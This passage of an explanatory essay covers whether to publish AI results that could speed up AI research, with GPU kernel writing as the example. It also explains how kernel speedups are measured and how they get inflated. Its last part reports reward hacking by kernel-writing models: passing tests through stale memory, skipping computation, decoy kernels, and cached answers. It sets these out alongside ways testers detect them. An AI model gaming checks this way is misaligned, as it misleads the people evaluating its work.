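# Publishing AI capability results that could accelerate AI research

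## What a capability result is and how its release could speed up AI research

A capability result is a published finding about what an AI system can do, along with any code, data or outputs released with it. Most capability results add to readers' knowledge of AI and have little further effect. A few concern work that AI research depends on, and publishing one of these may help other developers build more capable systems sooner. Researchers disagree about how large that effect is and what, if anything, an author should withhold because of it.

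Suppose a small team connects a language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text and code) to software that lets it run code, read the results and try again. The team finds that this AI agent can rewrite programs for AI chips so that they run much faster. The team now has a headline number, a set of test tasks, the faster programs and the agent that wrote them, and it can publish all, some or none of these. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, came out of a project like this.

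### Kernels and why their speed matters

Most large AI models train and run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform thousands of arithmetic operations at the same time. Researchers usually write a model in PyTorch, a software library in which one line of code can stand for a whole operation, such as multiplying two matrices. The GPU carries out that operation by running a kernel, a small low-level program written for it. Two kernels can give the same answer at very different speeds, depending largely on how they divide the work across the chip and how often they move numbers to and from memory.

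For example, one task in Stanford's *KernelBench*, which tests whether language models can write kernels, is to multiply two matrices, halve the result, add up each row and rescale the sums. With a separate kernel for each step, each would write its output to memory for the next one to read back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, wrote a single kernel that does all four steps, and it ran about three times as fast as the PyTorch version.

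A few kinds of kernel account for most of the computation in a large model. NVIDIA, which designs the GPUs, says that matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which a language model relates each word to the others) make up more than 90% of the computation in running a language model. Training may have a different bottleneck. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (Sul, Brown and colleagues) reports that at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, the mixture-of-experts layer could take more than half of the training time. This layer sends each fragment of text to a few of many specialized sub-networks. A new kernel for it let Cursor's training system process 1.41 times as much text per second.

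The effect of faster kernels on a whole training run varies widely. In NVIDIA's *Boosting MoE Training Throughput with Advanced Fusion Kernels*, kernels 1.3 to 2 times as fast as the unfused versions contributed an 8% improvement in one model's training setup and 93% in another's. Estimates of the savings also vary widely. METR put the worldwide savings from optimized kernels at at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but in a footnote to the same text, it estimated tens of billions by assuming that good kernels often cut data-center costs by 30%.

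A developer can keep such savings or spend them on a larger model or more experiments. Kernels also affect which ideas researchers can test fairly. The Stanford team describes a researcher whose new form of attention ought to be 30% more efficient, but whose first PyTorch version runs five times slower than ordinary attention, which has had years of kernel work. Finding out whether the idea is any good then takes weeks of specialist programming. An agent that did this work in an afternoon would save money on chips and shorten the wait between having an idea and testing it.

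Better models write better kernels, which make it cheaper to train and test the next models, which may write better kernels again. Kernel writing suits AI agents unusually well because a computer can check each attempt by running the new kernel on random inputs, comparing its outputs with those of the original code and timing both. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents started from a PyTorch version of each operation, a description of the workload, a command for running the test and a short set of reusable optimization skills. They produced leading kernels for NVIDIA's B200 chip while reading and writing about 1.9 billion tokens (word fragments), and nobody on the team wrote or tuned a kernel by hand. Kernels are only one input to AI research, so a strong result in kernel writing is not enough by itself to make the whole cycle fast.

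### What other developers gain from each part of a release

Even without code or a method, other developers can tell from the headline number that the result is achievable. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, uses the example of the nuclear bomb: demonstrating that one is possible makes it more likely that somebody else will try to build one and succeed. The number can also help people get funding. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, observe that a scammer who sees the use of a new technique may have to convince a superior that it is worth the cost. An engineer who wants chips and staff for a kernel-writing agent has the same problem, and can cite somebody else's published speedup. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) also warns that developers who learn from shared results that they are falling behind may sacrifice safety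 to catch up. These effects weaken with repetition. Several groups have now reported agents that write fast kernels, so a well-informed developer would learn little from another such report.

A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with an automatic way of scoring them, gives others a target to optimize for. In kernel work, the scoring program can both rank finished systems and supply the feedback from which a system learns. KernelBench has 250 core tasks, which the Stanford team chose not to split into training and test sets. According to Diario TI's *La IA escribe kernels para GPU*, an article on a Spanish-language technology site, the best models in the original evaluation matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of tasks. A later system, CUDA Agent, beat the code from PyTorch's automatic optimizer on 100%, 100% and 92% of the tasks at the benchmark's three levels of difficulty. The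 benchmark doesn't explain all of that rise, because language models improved over the same period, and stricter tests have erased the apparent gains of some other systems on these tasks. But it gave CUDA Agent's developers a common public measure and saved them the work of building one.

The generated kernels are the part that another developer can use the same day. Mixture-of-Kittens shows how useful a published kernel may be. Cursor's engineers present it as their own design, not an AI system's output, but it helps the recipient equally whoever wrote it. Sul and colleagues built it for a layer design shared by several families of openly available models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, so many developers could adopt it. But they also built it for one kind of machine, a rack of 72 linked NVIDIA GPUs, and it is much less useful to developers with other hardware. Kernels from a benchmark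 can be even more specialized, since KernelBench checks them only on inputs of fixed sizes. Generated kernels can also serve as training examples. When METR trained an older model further on its agents' best kernels, that model nearly caught up with a newer one on a small set of harder tasks.

A kernel speeds up one operation, whereas the scaffold (the software around a model that lets it plan, run code, see results and try again) can produce kernels for operations and chips that its authors never tried. The scaffold's code and prompts are therefore more useful to developers whose needs differ from the authors'. Keeping the code private may not stop others from rebuilding the scaffold, as the history of AlphaEvolve suggests. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the search builds on the best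 ones. Google DeepMind described the system in a paper but released no implementation, as the developer codelion (2025) pointed out in *Show HN*, so codelion wrote one.

*OpenEvolve* (2025) presents that version, which anyone may use. On one of the problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii, it reached 2.634, compared with Google's 2.635. This result is much easier to reproduce than AlphaEvolve's improvements to Google's data centers, which are not among the two worked examples in *OpenEvolve*. Ten months after *OpenEvolve*, *Kernel-Smith* (2026) adapted its open code, which had been built from a published description, into an agent that writes GPU kernels. At each step the agent receives the original code and a sample of earlier kernels, some fast and some merely different, and proposes a new one. The evaluator returns error messages,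 correctness results and running times along with the score to guide the next attempt.

A training method is also a recipe, but for changing the model itself. CUDA Agent combined synthetic practice data with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. The training environment checked and timed each kernel. Readers of the recipe avoid some dead ends but still have to pay for the computing, so a published training method is probably most useful to laboratories that already have plenty of chips.

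Anyone who receives a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, avoids most of that expense because they already have the trained model. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement from the Chinese company Moonshot that its model Kimi K2.5 was the foundation of Composer 2, Cursor's coding model, which Cursor trained further under a commercial agreement. Sul and colleagues name the same Kimi model as the base of the later Composer 2.5. While training Composer, Cursor developed Mixture-of-Kittens, a kernel that speeds up the training of models of that kind, and has since given it away.

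Nobody can recall weights or code after release. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the access ratchet, meaning that access to a technology widens and does not generally narrow again. They also describe a composition problem, in which two pieces of research that seem innocent become dangerous together. Releases can combine to speed up AI research in the same way. A public benchmark and an open scaffold are each fairly modest contributions, but together they make up most of a kernel-writing agent. An author who considers only their own release will therefore tend to underestimate what it adds.

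### Why acceleration is a different worry from misuse

Most early writing on whether to withhold AI research was about misuse, such as fraud, weapons and hacking. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) discusses whether researchers should delay or withhold some findings for security reasons. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, examines whether publishing AI research reduces misuse or adds to it. With misuse, one can at least outline an attacker, a victim and a harmful act.

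A faster kernel does not fit that description. Developers who download it use it as intended, to train or run models at lower cost. Any harm would come from many developers moving faster at once, which leaves less time for safety research, regulation and public understanding. No one can point to a single attacker or victim. Bostrom distinguishes enemy hazards, in which information strengthens an adversary, from development hazards, in which progress in a field creates capabilities with bad consequences, whoever the current competitors are.

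Precautions against misuse often do little about acceleration. A laboratory that worries about voice-cloning scams can vet the people who ask for its model, or wait until telephone companies have defenses in place. Vetting does almost nothing against acceleration, because the most reputable applicants may be the ones who would make the fastest progress. The fact that no one has abused a kernel so far is not much comfort either. Delay may still help, but only until someone else publishes something equivalent, so the argument depends on the release's counterfactual effect, which is the difference it makes compared with what others would have found or built anyway. People also disagree about whether acceleration is harmful at all. Bostrom says that a risk attached to a development does not make it bad on balance, and anyone who expects advanced AI to be mostly safe and useful will count faster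 progress as a benefit.

Worries about misuse and about faster AI research overlap, because faster progress means that models criminals could misuse arrive sooner. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* treats the spread of dangerous capabilities and their faster development as a single hazard of sharing test materials. But a kernel that is harmless by every test for misuse can still speed up AI research.

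### Publication norms

A publication norm is a shared expectation about what researchers publish, when, how and to whom. "Publication" here includes preprints, blog posts and open-source code, as it does in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a set of recommendations from Partnership on AI, a body that brings together AI companies, academics and civil-society groups. This broad definition suits kernel research, much of which appears as blog posts with links to the code. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, divide the subject into five questions: what the release options are, when to use each, what process decides, who takes part in the decision, and who manages and pays for it all.

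An individual author can adopt a publication norm alone. The Face2Face researchers, for example, chose not to share the code for their system, which alters facial expressions in video. A laboratory can set a norm for all its staff. Google stated in 2019 that it generally shares research but reviews the potential for abuse first, and OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages. Conferences have some power because researchers want their papers accepted. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest in the field, required authors to submit statements about the impact of their work and rejected four papers on ethical grounds. However, a conference can't control what an author posts on a blog. A government can turn a norm into a rule by classifying research or attaching conditions to its funding, but only within its jurisdiction.

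None of these norm-holders was fully open to begin with. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that laboratories often leave out the models, data and code needed for straightforward replication, often for practical or commercial reasons. An outsider may therefore find it hard to tell whether a laboratory is withholding a kernel out of caution or to protect a trade secret.

Researchers feel much more strongly about sharing some parts of a release than others. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Of the respondents, 84% said that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. 59% agreed that institutions should discuss the ethical implications of research before publishing it. The survey predates agents that write competitive kernels,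 and opinions may have changed since. If they haven't, researchers are least willing to hold back the description of how a system works, and an outside developer needed only a published description to build a working version of AlphaEvolve.

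## How a speedup is calculated against a baseline

A speedup is the ratio of two running times. An engineer times the existing program (the baseline), then times the new one on the same input and the same chip:

speedup = baseline's running time ÷ new program's running time

A speedup of 2 means the new program takes half as long as the baseline, and a speedup of 0.5 means it takes twice as long. Some authors write the speedup as a percentage, so 180% of the baseline's performance is a speedup of 1.8. Published figures usually average the speedup over many tasks. The average depends on how good the new code is and on the author's choices about what to time and how to count it.

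### A worked example

Suppose an agent rewrites four operations that each take 10 milliseconds (ms) in PyTorch, and the new kernels take 5, 10, 12 and 1 ms. The third kernel is slower than the original code, so a sensible user would keep the original for that task. An author may therefore allow a fallback, which means counting the baseline's time wherever the new kernel is slower, so that the speedup on that task is 1. The table gives the results with fallback, first against PyTorch and then against a stronger baseline, the same four operations compiled by an automatic optimizer.

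| | Against PyTorch (10, 10, 10 and 10 ms) | Against compiled code (6, 8, 10 and 2 ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Speedups with fallback | 2, 1, 1, 10 | 1.2, 1, 1, 2 |
| Arithmetic mean | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Geometric mean | 2.11 | 1.24 |
| Speedup in total time | 1.54 | 1.08 |
| fast_1 | 50% | 50% |

The arithmetic mean adds up the speedups and divides by four. Against PyTorch, the last task contributes 10 of the total of 14, so a single kernel largely determines the result. The geometric mean multiplies the four speedups, which gives 20, and takes the fourth root. With this mean, a doubling and a halving cancel out. If one kernel is twice as fast as the baseline and another is half as fast, the geometric mean is 1, whereas the arithmetic mean is 1.25. Geometric means also make it easier to compare two AI systems because, without fallback, the ratio between their scores is the same whichever baseline they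 share.

The total-time figure divides the sum of the old times (40 ms) by the sum of the new ones (26 ms). A user who runs each operation once would notice only this figure. The tenfold speedup has less effect on this figure because it can't save more than the 10 ms the operation originally took.

The last row, fast_1, is the share of tasks on which the new kernel is correct and its speedup exceeds 1. It is the same in both columns because it doesn't depend on how far the speedup exceeds 1. But fast_1.5, which raises the threshold to 1.5, is 50% against PyTorch and 25% against the compiled code.

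Fallback matters most when the new kernels and the baseline have similar run times. Without it, the new kernels take 28 ms in total, which is faster than PyTorch's 40 ms but slower than the compiled code's 26 ms. The right-hand column shows an 8% gain only because the user may keep the old code for two of the four tasks.

The arithmetic and geometric means of published speedups can differ widely. *LLM4LLM* (2026) lists the speedups of several systems on the middle level of KernelBench, where each task chains several operations. On NVIDIA's H100 chip, KernelBlaster has an arithmetic mean of 10.22 and a geometric mean of 2.59.

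None of these averages accounts for how often each operation runs. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) took its tasks from recordings of Alibaba's systems, which run on more than 10,000 accelerator chips, and weighted each one by its share of the running time. Five of the 30 operations carried about 64% of the weight. On a measure of hardware efficiency, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.129 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.104 when every operation counted equally. With the weights, the gap widened to 0.107 against 0.059, because Opus did badly on some of the operations that take up the most time.

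### The choice of baseline

Plain PyTorch, called eager mode, runs a program one operation at a time. It is a strong baseline for a single matrix multiplication because it uses cuBLAS, a library that NVIDIA has tuned heavily for its own chips. It is a weaker baseline for a chain of operations because it runs a separate kernel for each step.

PyTorch's automatic optimizer, torch.compile, is sometimes an easier baseline to beat than eager mode. It merges steps across the whole chain of operations where it can, but it also adds some overhead to every run, which matters for small operations. In the first KernelBench results, DeepSeek R1 beat eager mode on 12% of the single-operation tasks and torch.compile on 38%.

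Companies that serve language models to many users often run them on frameworks such as vLLM and SGLang, which include kernels tuned by specialists. Yang and colleagues compared each agent's kernels with these and with torch.compile's. On the median operation, GPT-5.5's kernels were 3.06 times as fast as torch.compile's and 0.85 times as fast as the tuned ones. A company that replaced its tuned kernels with GPT-5.5's would therefore usually lose speed, although the first comparison alone suggests a threefold gain.

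Production software also improves, which slowly shrinks any speedup measured against it. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' kernels with the ones that production frameworks ship, so it fixes the version of each framework. In the four months before the versions were fixed, the baseline for the median model drifted by 1% to 9%.

The limits of the chip itself give a baseline that stays put. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), Lin, Modi and colleagues at NVIDIA work out the shortest time in which a given chip could possibly do each task. They count the arithmetic operations and divide by the chip's peak rate of arithmetic, then count the bytes that must travel to and from memory and divide by the peak rate of transfer. The larger of the two times is the limit. If B is the baseline's time, N the new kernel's time and L the limit, the kernel's score is:

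score = (B − L) ÷ ((N − L) + (B − L))

A kernel that only matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. A kernel that cuts a task from 10 ms to 5 ms has a speedup of 2. If the limit is 4 ms, that kernel scores 0.86 and there is little left to gain. If the limit is 1 ms, it scores 0.69, and a kernel that reached the limit would be five times as fast.

Across the benchmark's 235 tasks, Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the chip's limit, so speedup was a poor guide to how much faster a kernel could still get. A kernel could be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum time possible on the chip.

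Even this baseline assumes that a kernel must do as much work as the PyTorch version, but a better algorithm may need less. *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found an example in a step from Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training. The PyTorch version updates a large rectangular matrix five times. An equivalent method does most of its computation on smaller square matrices and returns to the rectangular one only occasionally. Several agents' kernels used such shortcuts and finished in less than the supposed minimum time. Some of their scores were above 1 and others below 0, so Li and colleagues did not report this kind of score.

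### Input sizes, precision and tolerance

Starting a kernel takes a small, fixed amount of time, however much data the kernel then processes. Suppose each start costs 5 microseconds, and a chain of four operations needs 1 microsecond of computing per operation. Four separate kernels take 24 microseconds. A merged kernel takes 9, for a speedup of 2.7. With a thousand times as much data, the times are 4,020 and 4,005 microseconds, and the speedup has all but vanished. (Real merged kernels also save memory traffic, which this example leaves out.)

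Many of the original KernelBench tasks were so small that startup time could dominate the measured time and hide the difference between a good kernel and a naive one, according to Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*. The lab resized the tasks in the first two levels so each would run for 1 to 15 ms on an H100. In Gimlet Labs' *Speeding up PyTorch inference on Apple devices with AI-generated Metal kernels*, the company's kernels averaged 1.87 times the baseline's speed on the old tasks and 1.24 times on the new ones. The revision also made the correctness tests stricter, so the new sizes may not explain the whole drop.

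A kernel written for one input size has an advantage over a library that must handle every size, because it can fix its loop lengths and memory layout in advance. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) accept this as ordinary engineering practice in *KernelBench-Verified*. However, the speedup may not carry over to other input sizes or chips. DeepSeek R1's kernels for KernelBench's chained operations beat PyTorch on 36% of tasks on NVIDIA's L40S chip and 47% on its A10G.

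Numerical precision can matter more than any of this. Computers store a number in a fixed number of bits, 32 in the format called FP32 and 16 in FP16 and BF16. Using fewer bits means moving less data, and it lets the program use the chip's tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers very quickly. NVIDIA's chips since 2020 offer a compromise called TF32, in which the program keeps its 32-bit numbers but the tensor cores round them before multiplying. A PyTorch user can turn it on with one line of code, and it makes some matrix multiplications up to eight times as fast.

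The original KernelBench baseline left TF32 off, so a model that only switched on the tensor cores got credit for a large speedup. Zhang and colleagues at Meta and Stanford turned TF32 on in the baseline and retimed kernels from seven models. On the chained operations, GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup fell from 1.67 to 0.88, though its kernels were unchanged. Over all the tasks, with stricter correctness tests as well, it fell from 1.43 to 0.88, and no other model scored higher.

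In BF16, where PyTorch uses the tensor cores by default, GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on the chained operations. The gain came from merging steps, which is the kind of improvement the benchmark was built to detect.

A correctness test with a looser tolerance also lets an agent give up more precision for speed. The test must accept small differences because two correct kernels rarely give identical answers, since adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding. Zhang and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.001 for FP32 and 0.01 for BF16. Yang and colleagues allowed an absolute error of 0.01 plus a relative error of 5%. Lin and colleagues ran each reference program repeatedly on random inputs to find how much error to allow, then added a margin of 25%. They let a kernel compute in lower precision than the task specifies if it stays within a tight tolerance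 and returns its answer in the original format.

Timing also needs care, because chips change speed as they heat up and run faster when the data is already in their fast local memory. Lin and colleagues lock the chip's clock, clear one of its memory caches before each timed run, and average three rounds of 50 runs after a warm-up.

### Repeated attempts and failed ones

Language models give different answers to the same request, so an author can ask for several kernels and score only the fastest correct one, which is called best-of-k scoring. Suppose the agent in the worked example makes a second attempt at each task, and these kernels take 8, 6, 9 and 4 ms. Their geometric mean speedup over PyTorch is 1.55, which is worse than the first set's. But picking the fastest correct kernel for each task gives times of 5, 6, 9 and 1 ms, a geometric mean speedup of 2.47, and a fast_1 of 100%.

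In the original KernelBench experiments, DeepSeek V3 beat PyTorch on 4% of the chained operations with one attempt and on 37% with 100. But on a group of 34 convolutions (operations common in image processing), the model did not write a single correct kernel in 100 attempts.

Best-of-k fairly describes what a user could get, since a computer can check and time every candidate and the user can keep the fastest correct one. But a result for k = 100 takes far more compute to produce than a result for k = 1, so a comparison between models should use the same k for each. A smaller problem is that the fastest measured time out of many is partly luck, so an author should time the winning kernel again before reporting it.

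Authors also score failures differently. With fallback, a task without a correct kernel counts as a speedup of 1. Zhang and colleagues leave such tasks out of the average speedup and report the share of correct answers separately. Li and colleagues give them 0.5, and Yang and colleagues give an operation 0 if the agent has no correct kernel for any of its input sizes.

The rule for counting failures can change a score noticeably. In D2K-Bench, Kimi K3 produced valid kernels for 22 of 26 tasks and scored 1.16. Its score would have been about 1.29 if the four failures had counted as 1, and about 1.35 if they had been left out. Leaving failures out is the most flattering rule if the tasks a model fails are also the ones where large speedups are hard to get.

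### KernelBench and METR's 2025 study

Stanford's KernelBench, published in February 2025, set the pattern for most of this work. Its 250 tasks are divided into three levels, with 100 single operations, 100 chains of operations and 50 complete models, including AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The model being tested can write its faster version in any programming language, and the test checks the answers on five random inputs.

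The Stanford team wanted one number that would cover both correctness and speed, because some models write a few very fast kernels and others write many correct but slow ones. Their measure is:

fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel and a speedup above p) ÷ (all tasks)

fast_p is the share of all tasks for which a model's answer is correct and more than p times as fast as the baseline. At p = 0, it is the share of correct answers, and raising p makes the test harder without any new tasks. Failures stay in the denominator, so skipping difficult tasks doesn't raise a model's score. All speedups above p count equally, however large. But fast_1 stops being informative once a system beats the baseline on nearly every task, as CUDA Agent later did.

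With one attempt per task on an L40S GPU, DeepSeek R1 beat eager PyTorch on 12% of the single operations, 36% of the chains and 2% of the complete models. OpenAI's o1 did so on 10%, 24% and 12%, and GPT-4o on 4%, 5% and 0%. Most of the failures were kernels that didn't run or gave wrong answers. When the team gave the models error messages and timings and let them revise their kernels several times, the best scores rose to 43%, 72% and 18%.

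In a study also from February 2025, METR tested its suspicion that such results understated what the models could do. It removed KernelBench tasks that failed its quality filters and added 14 based on newer workloads, because much of the original set came from older kinds of model. It then built an agent that wrote many kernels for each task, tested them and kept the best. With this agent, the best single model reached an average speedup of 1.81, compared with 1.05 for the original KernelBench attempts. Taking the fastest kernel that any of the models had written for each task raised the average to 2.01.

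Zhang and colleagues credit METR with introducing this kind of search to kernel evaluation and showing how much the result depends on spending. The 2.01 figure extends best-of-k by including attempts from several models.

Two of the limits METR listed for its study affect how to read the speedups. The baselines were naive, so the speedup of 1.81 is an improvement over code that nobody had tried hard to optimize. METR also had no human comparison, so it could not tell whether a kernel engineer given the same tasks would have done much better than the agent, or about as well at far greater cost.

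### Stanford's AI-generated kernels

Three months later, in May 2025, a Stanford group published a small set of kernels with much more striking numbers. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn’t Mean to Publish (Yet)* compares each one with the matching PyTorch operation on an L40S, in FP32 and at one fixed input size:

| Operation | Share of PyTorch's performance |
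|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 101.3% |
| Softmax (turns scores into probabilities) | 111.8% |
| Convolution | 179.9% |
| Convolution, activation and pooling together | 290.1% |
| Layer normalization (rescales a layer's values) | 484.4% |

The Decoder's *AI-generated CUDA kernels outperform PyTorch in several GPU-heavy machine learning benchmarks* describes how OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed optimization ideas in ordinary language, then wrote several kernels for each. The researchers tested all the kernels at once and carried only the fastest into the next round. The convolution kernel began at 20% of PyTorch's speed and reached nearly 180% after 13 rounds.

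These are highlights, so they do not show how the method would do on an average task. Using FP32 also helped the reported speedups, because large language models mostly run in 16 bits or fewer and vendors have put most of their tuning effort there. According to The Decoder, the group's FP16 matrix multiplication reached only 52% of PyTorch's speed, and its version of FlashAttention, a well-known kernel for the attention step, reached 9%. The method therefore looked superhuman on layer normalization in FP32 but very weak on the operations that matter most for language models.

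### AI kernel writing in late 2026

Several tests from 2026 use expert kernels as the baseline, and agents have done better on the more recent ones. In July, Yang and colleagues reported that none of six agents beat Alibaba's production kernels on the median operation. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, at 0.99 times their speed. GPT-5.5 had the highest weighted score, at 10.7% of the hardware limit.

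Those agents were at a disadvantage because they had to write for a non-NVIDIA accelerator in FlyDSL, a programming language that hardly appears in the models' training data. Yang and colleagues chose it to test whether the models could learn something unfamiliar, and then built an agent with its own library of reference kernels and optimization notes. In a smaller study, that agent's kernels ran faster than the production versions of both attention operations.

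Agents did far better on NVIDIA's B200 chip with much more time. Oliaro and colleagues ran five agents for a total of 6,900 hours. Three of them spent a median of 6 to 12 hours on each operation. Four of the five beat the production kernels, with geometric mean speedups ranging from about 1.6x on single operations to 6.5x on whole layers of a model.

The gains shrank when Oliaro and colleagues put the kernels back into complete models. Only 22 of 110 attempts to install an agent's full set of winning kernels produced a model that ran correctly. After the team removed the kernels that caused problems, the best overall speedup was 1.25, and in serving language models the results stayed within 6% of the production kernels. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, matched or beat KDA, a system that adds planning and review to the same Claude model, at every level when each kernel ran alone, but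 KDA scored three times as high on complete models. Once the team had removed the KDA kernels that broke models, all 11 test models gave correct results, compared with 6 for Claude Code.

Competitions give some outside confirmation that agents can do this work without help. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with 245 submissions in which the team's fully autonomous entry, with no code written or edited by a human, won first place in one track. Because the contest was for generated kernels, first place mainly shows that the entry beat other people's agents.

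The clearest comparison with experts is D2K-Bench, from October 2026. Li and colleagues chose 26 tasks for which experts had found a better algorithm or a better way to move the data, and took the expert kernels from software such as vLLM, SGLang and FlashAttention. Each of five models had 350 turns per task on a B200 GPU. The first correct kernel that Anthropic's Fable 5 wrote for each task was the baseline and scored 1. The expert kernels scored 2.33. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 2.68 without hints, so its kernels were about 15% faster than the experts'.

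The other four models fell well short. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.38 and GPT-5.6 Sol 1.31, a little under 60% of the experts' speed, and GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored just under 1.2. All of them would look far more impressive against a weaker baseline. Plain PyTorch scored 0.056 on the same scale, so GPT-6 Astra's kernels were roughly 48 times as fast as PyTorch and Opus 4.8's roughly 25 times.

The agents knew the exact input sizes on which Li and colleagues would time the kernels, and could tune for them. Each expert kernel came from general-purpose software and had to handle every size in its task. An expert with the same information and a few days to work might reduce GPT-6 Astra's 15% lead.

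Li and colleagues also reran every model with written guidance that explained the experts' designs but included none of their code. Opus 4.8's speedup rose from 1.38 to 2.31, almost level with the expert kernels, so it could implement most of the designs it had not come up with itself. GPT-6 Astra's speedup rose to 3.33, which made its kernels about 43% faster than the expert kernels described in the guidance.

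## How reported speedups turn out to be wrong and how they are checked

A weak baseline makes a speedup look more impressive, but the new kernel is still faster than that baseline. Other reported speedups are false because the kernel never did the work or the timer didn't measure it. Language models produce many such kernels when their score depends on speed. Researchers call this reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. The best-known case in kernel writing involved Sakana AI, a Japanese startup, in February 2025.

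### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

On February 20, 2025, Sakana announced an agent that translates PyTorch code into CUDA, the language for programming NVIDIA's GPUs, and then speeds up the result by varying and recombining its best kernels. The company claimed that common operations ran 10 to 100 times faster, and the newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted the claim a few days later. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported the largest speedups as 381 times for instance normalization, which rescales the values inside an image model, and 147 times for multiplying lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal. The median speedup over all 250 KernelBench tasks was 1.34 times, and the agent failed to match PyTorch on 64 of them.

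Sakana also released about 30,000 of the agent's kernels, with their running times and error messages, under a license that lets anyone reuse them. Its own test had marked 17,481 of them as correct. Lange and colleagues hoped that others would use the archive to train open models.

An X user who posts as main_horse timed one of the published kernels, for which Sakana had claimed a speedup of about 150 times, and found that it was three times slower than PyTorch. The correctness test could pass a kernel that left out some or all of the computation. A kernel writes its answer into a block of memory allocated by PyTorch, which reuses blocks that earlier operations no longer need without erasing them. Because the test had just run the original code, the block could still contain the correct answer. A kernel that skipped the work could then pass, and its measured speedup would be enormous because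 it had done so little.

Sakana had some warning of this. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company had already thrown out early results in which the agent reused the output of a previous PyTorch run. Six days before the launch, METR described a spurious result of its own with the same cause, which its staff found by inspecting a solution that was far too fast. METR had also removed flawed tasks from KernelBench. Lange and colleagues knew of that work but kept all the tasks so they could compare their results with the original ones, and relied on extra checks of their best kernels.

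By February 24 Sakana had admitted that the agent had exploited the test's memory handling and found other loopholes in the tasks. The company apologized to its readers for the oversight. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* summarizes a Nikkei Asia report in which Ha expected the corrected gains to be closer to 10% to 100%, or speedups of 1.1 to 2. The original median of 1.34 falls within that range, so readers who relied on it instead of the headline would have been roughly right.

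An updated copy of the report credits main_horse and gives fused 3D convolutions and multiplication by a diagonal matrix as examples of speedups of 50 times or more. These examples didn't last either. The web page that had announced the agent now carries the abstract of *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, the revision Sakana published in September 2025. For this revision, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of the agent on the first two levels of KernelBench and got an average speedup of 3.13, which fell to 1.49 when they excluded tasks they now considered compromised.

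Two examples of compromised tasks are a diagonal matrix multiplication with a 51x speedup and a fused 3D convolution with a 124x speedup. In the first, the PyTorch code writes out the whole diagonal matrix, zeros included, and does a full matrix multiplication. For a matrix with N rows, that takes N multiplications for each number in the answer, while the agent's kernel does only the one that is needed. In the second, the last steps apply a softmax to a single number, which always gives 1. The kernel's source code contains the loops for the convolution but ignores their result and fills in the constant.

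Sakana's new benchmark, robust-kbench, runs each kernel with several input sizes and several sets of starting weights. It also covers the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to adjust each weight. On these tasks, the agent's best speedup for the forward pass was about 2.5x.

### Kernels that skip the work

The simplest trick is to call PyTorch's own library and submit the result as a new kernel. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab has also seen models write a real kernel and then never call it. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), the model in training used decoys, such as a custom kernel that only copies the library's answer, or one that adds zeros and multiplies by ones. The team caught these with a program that traced which parts of the code could run and a second language model that read the code. Recording which kernels ran on the chip can also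 reveal library calls, because library kernels have recognizable names.

A library call may still speed up the user's code if it replaces a clumsy chain of operations with a better one, but that speedup isn't evidence that an AI system can write kernels. Counting library calls can greatly increase the reported speedup. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. In one configuration, its average speedup was 1.27 for kernels it had written itself and 2.28 when library-only solutions were also counted.

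Testers can fairly easily prevent the stale-memory exploit that misled Sakana. They can overwrite the memory between the two runs, or run the original code and the new kernel in separate processes so that neither can read what the other left in memory.

A kernel can also store its answer during the correctness test and return the stored copy during the timed runs. Lin and colleagues found this in 67 of the submissions to their benchmark, or 1.6%. Testers can prevent this by using fresh random inputs for the timed runs and checking those answers too, but only if the correct answer depends on the inputs. METR therefore removed or altered tasks whose outputs barely changed between sets of random inputs. It also changed the recurrent networks, which carry information from one call to the next, so that the test supplies this information explicitly. KernelBench v0.1 later did the same.

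### Tasks that need almost no work

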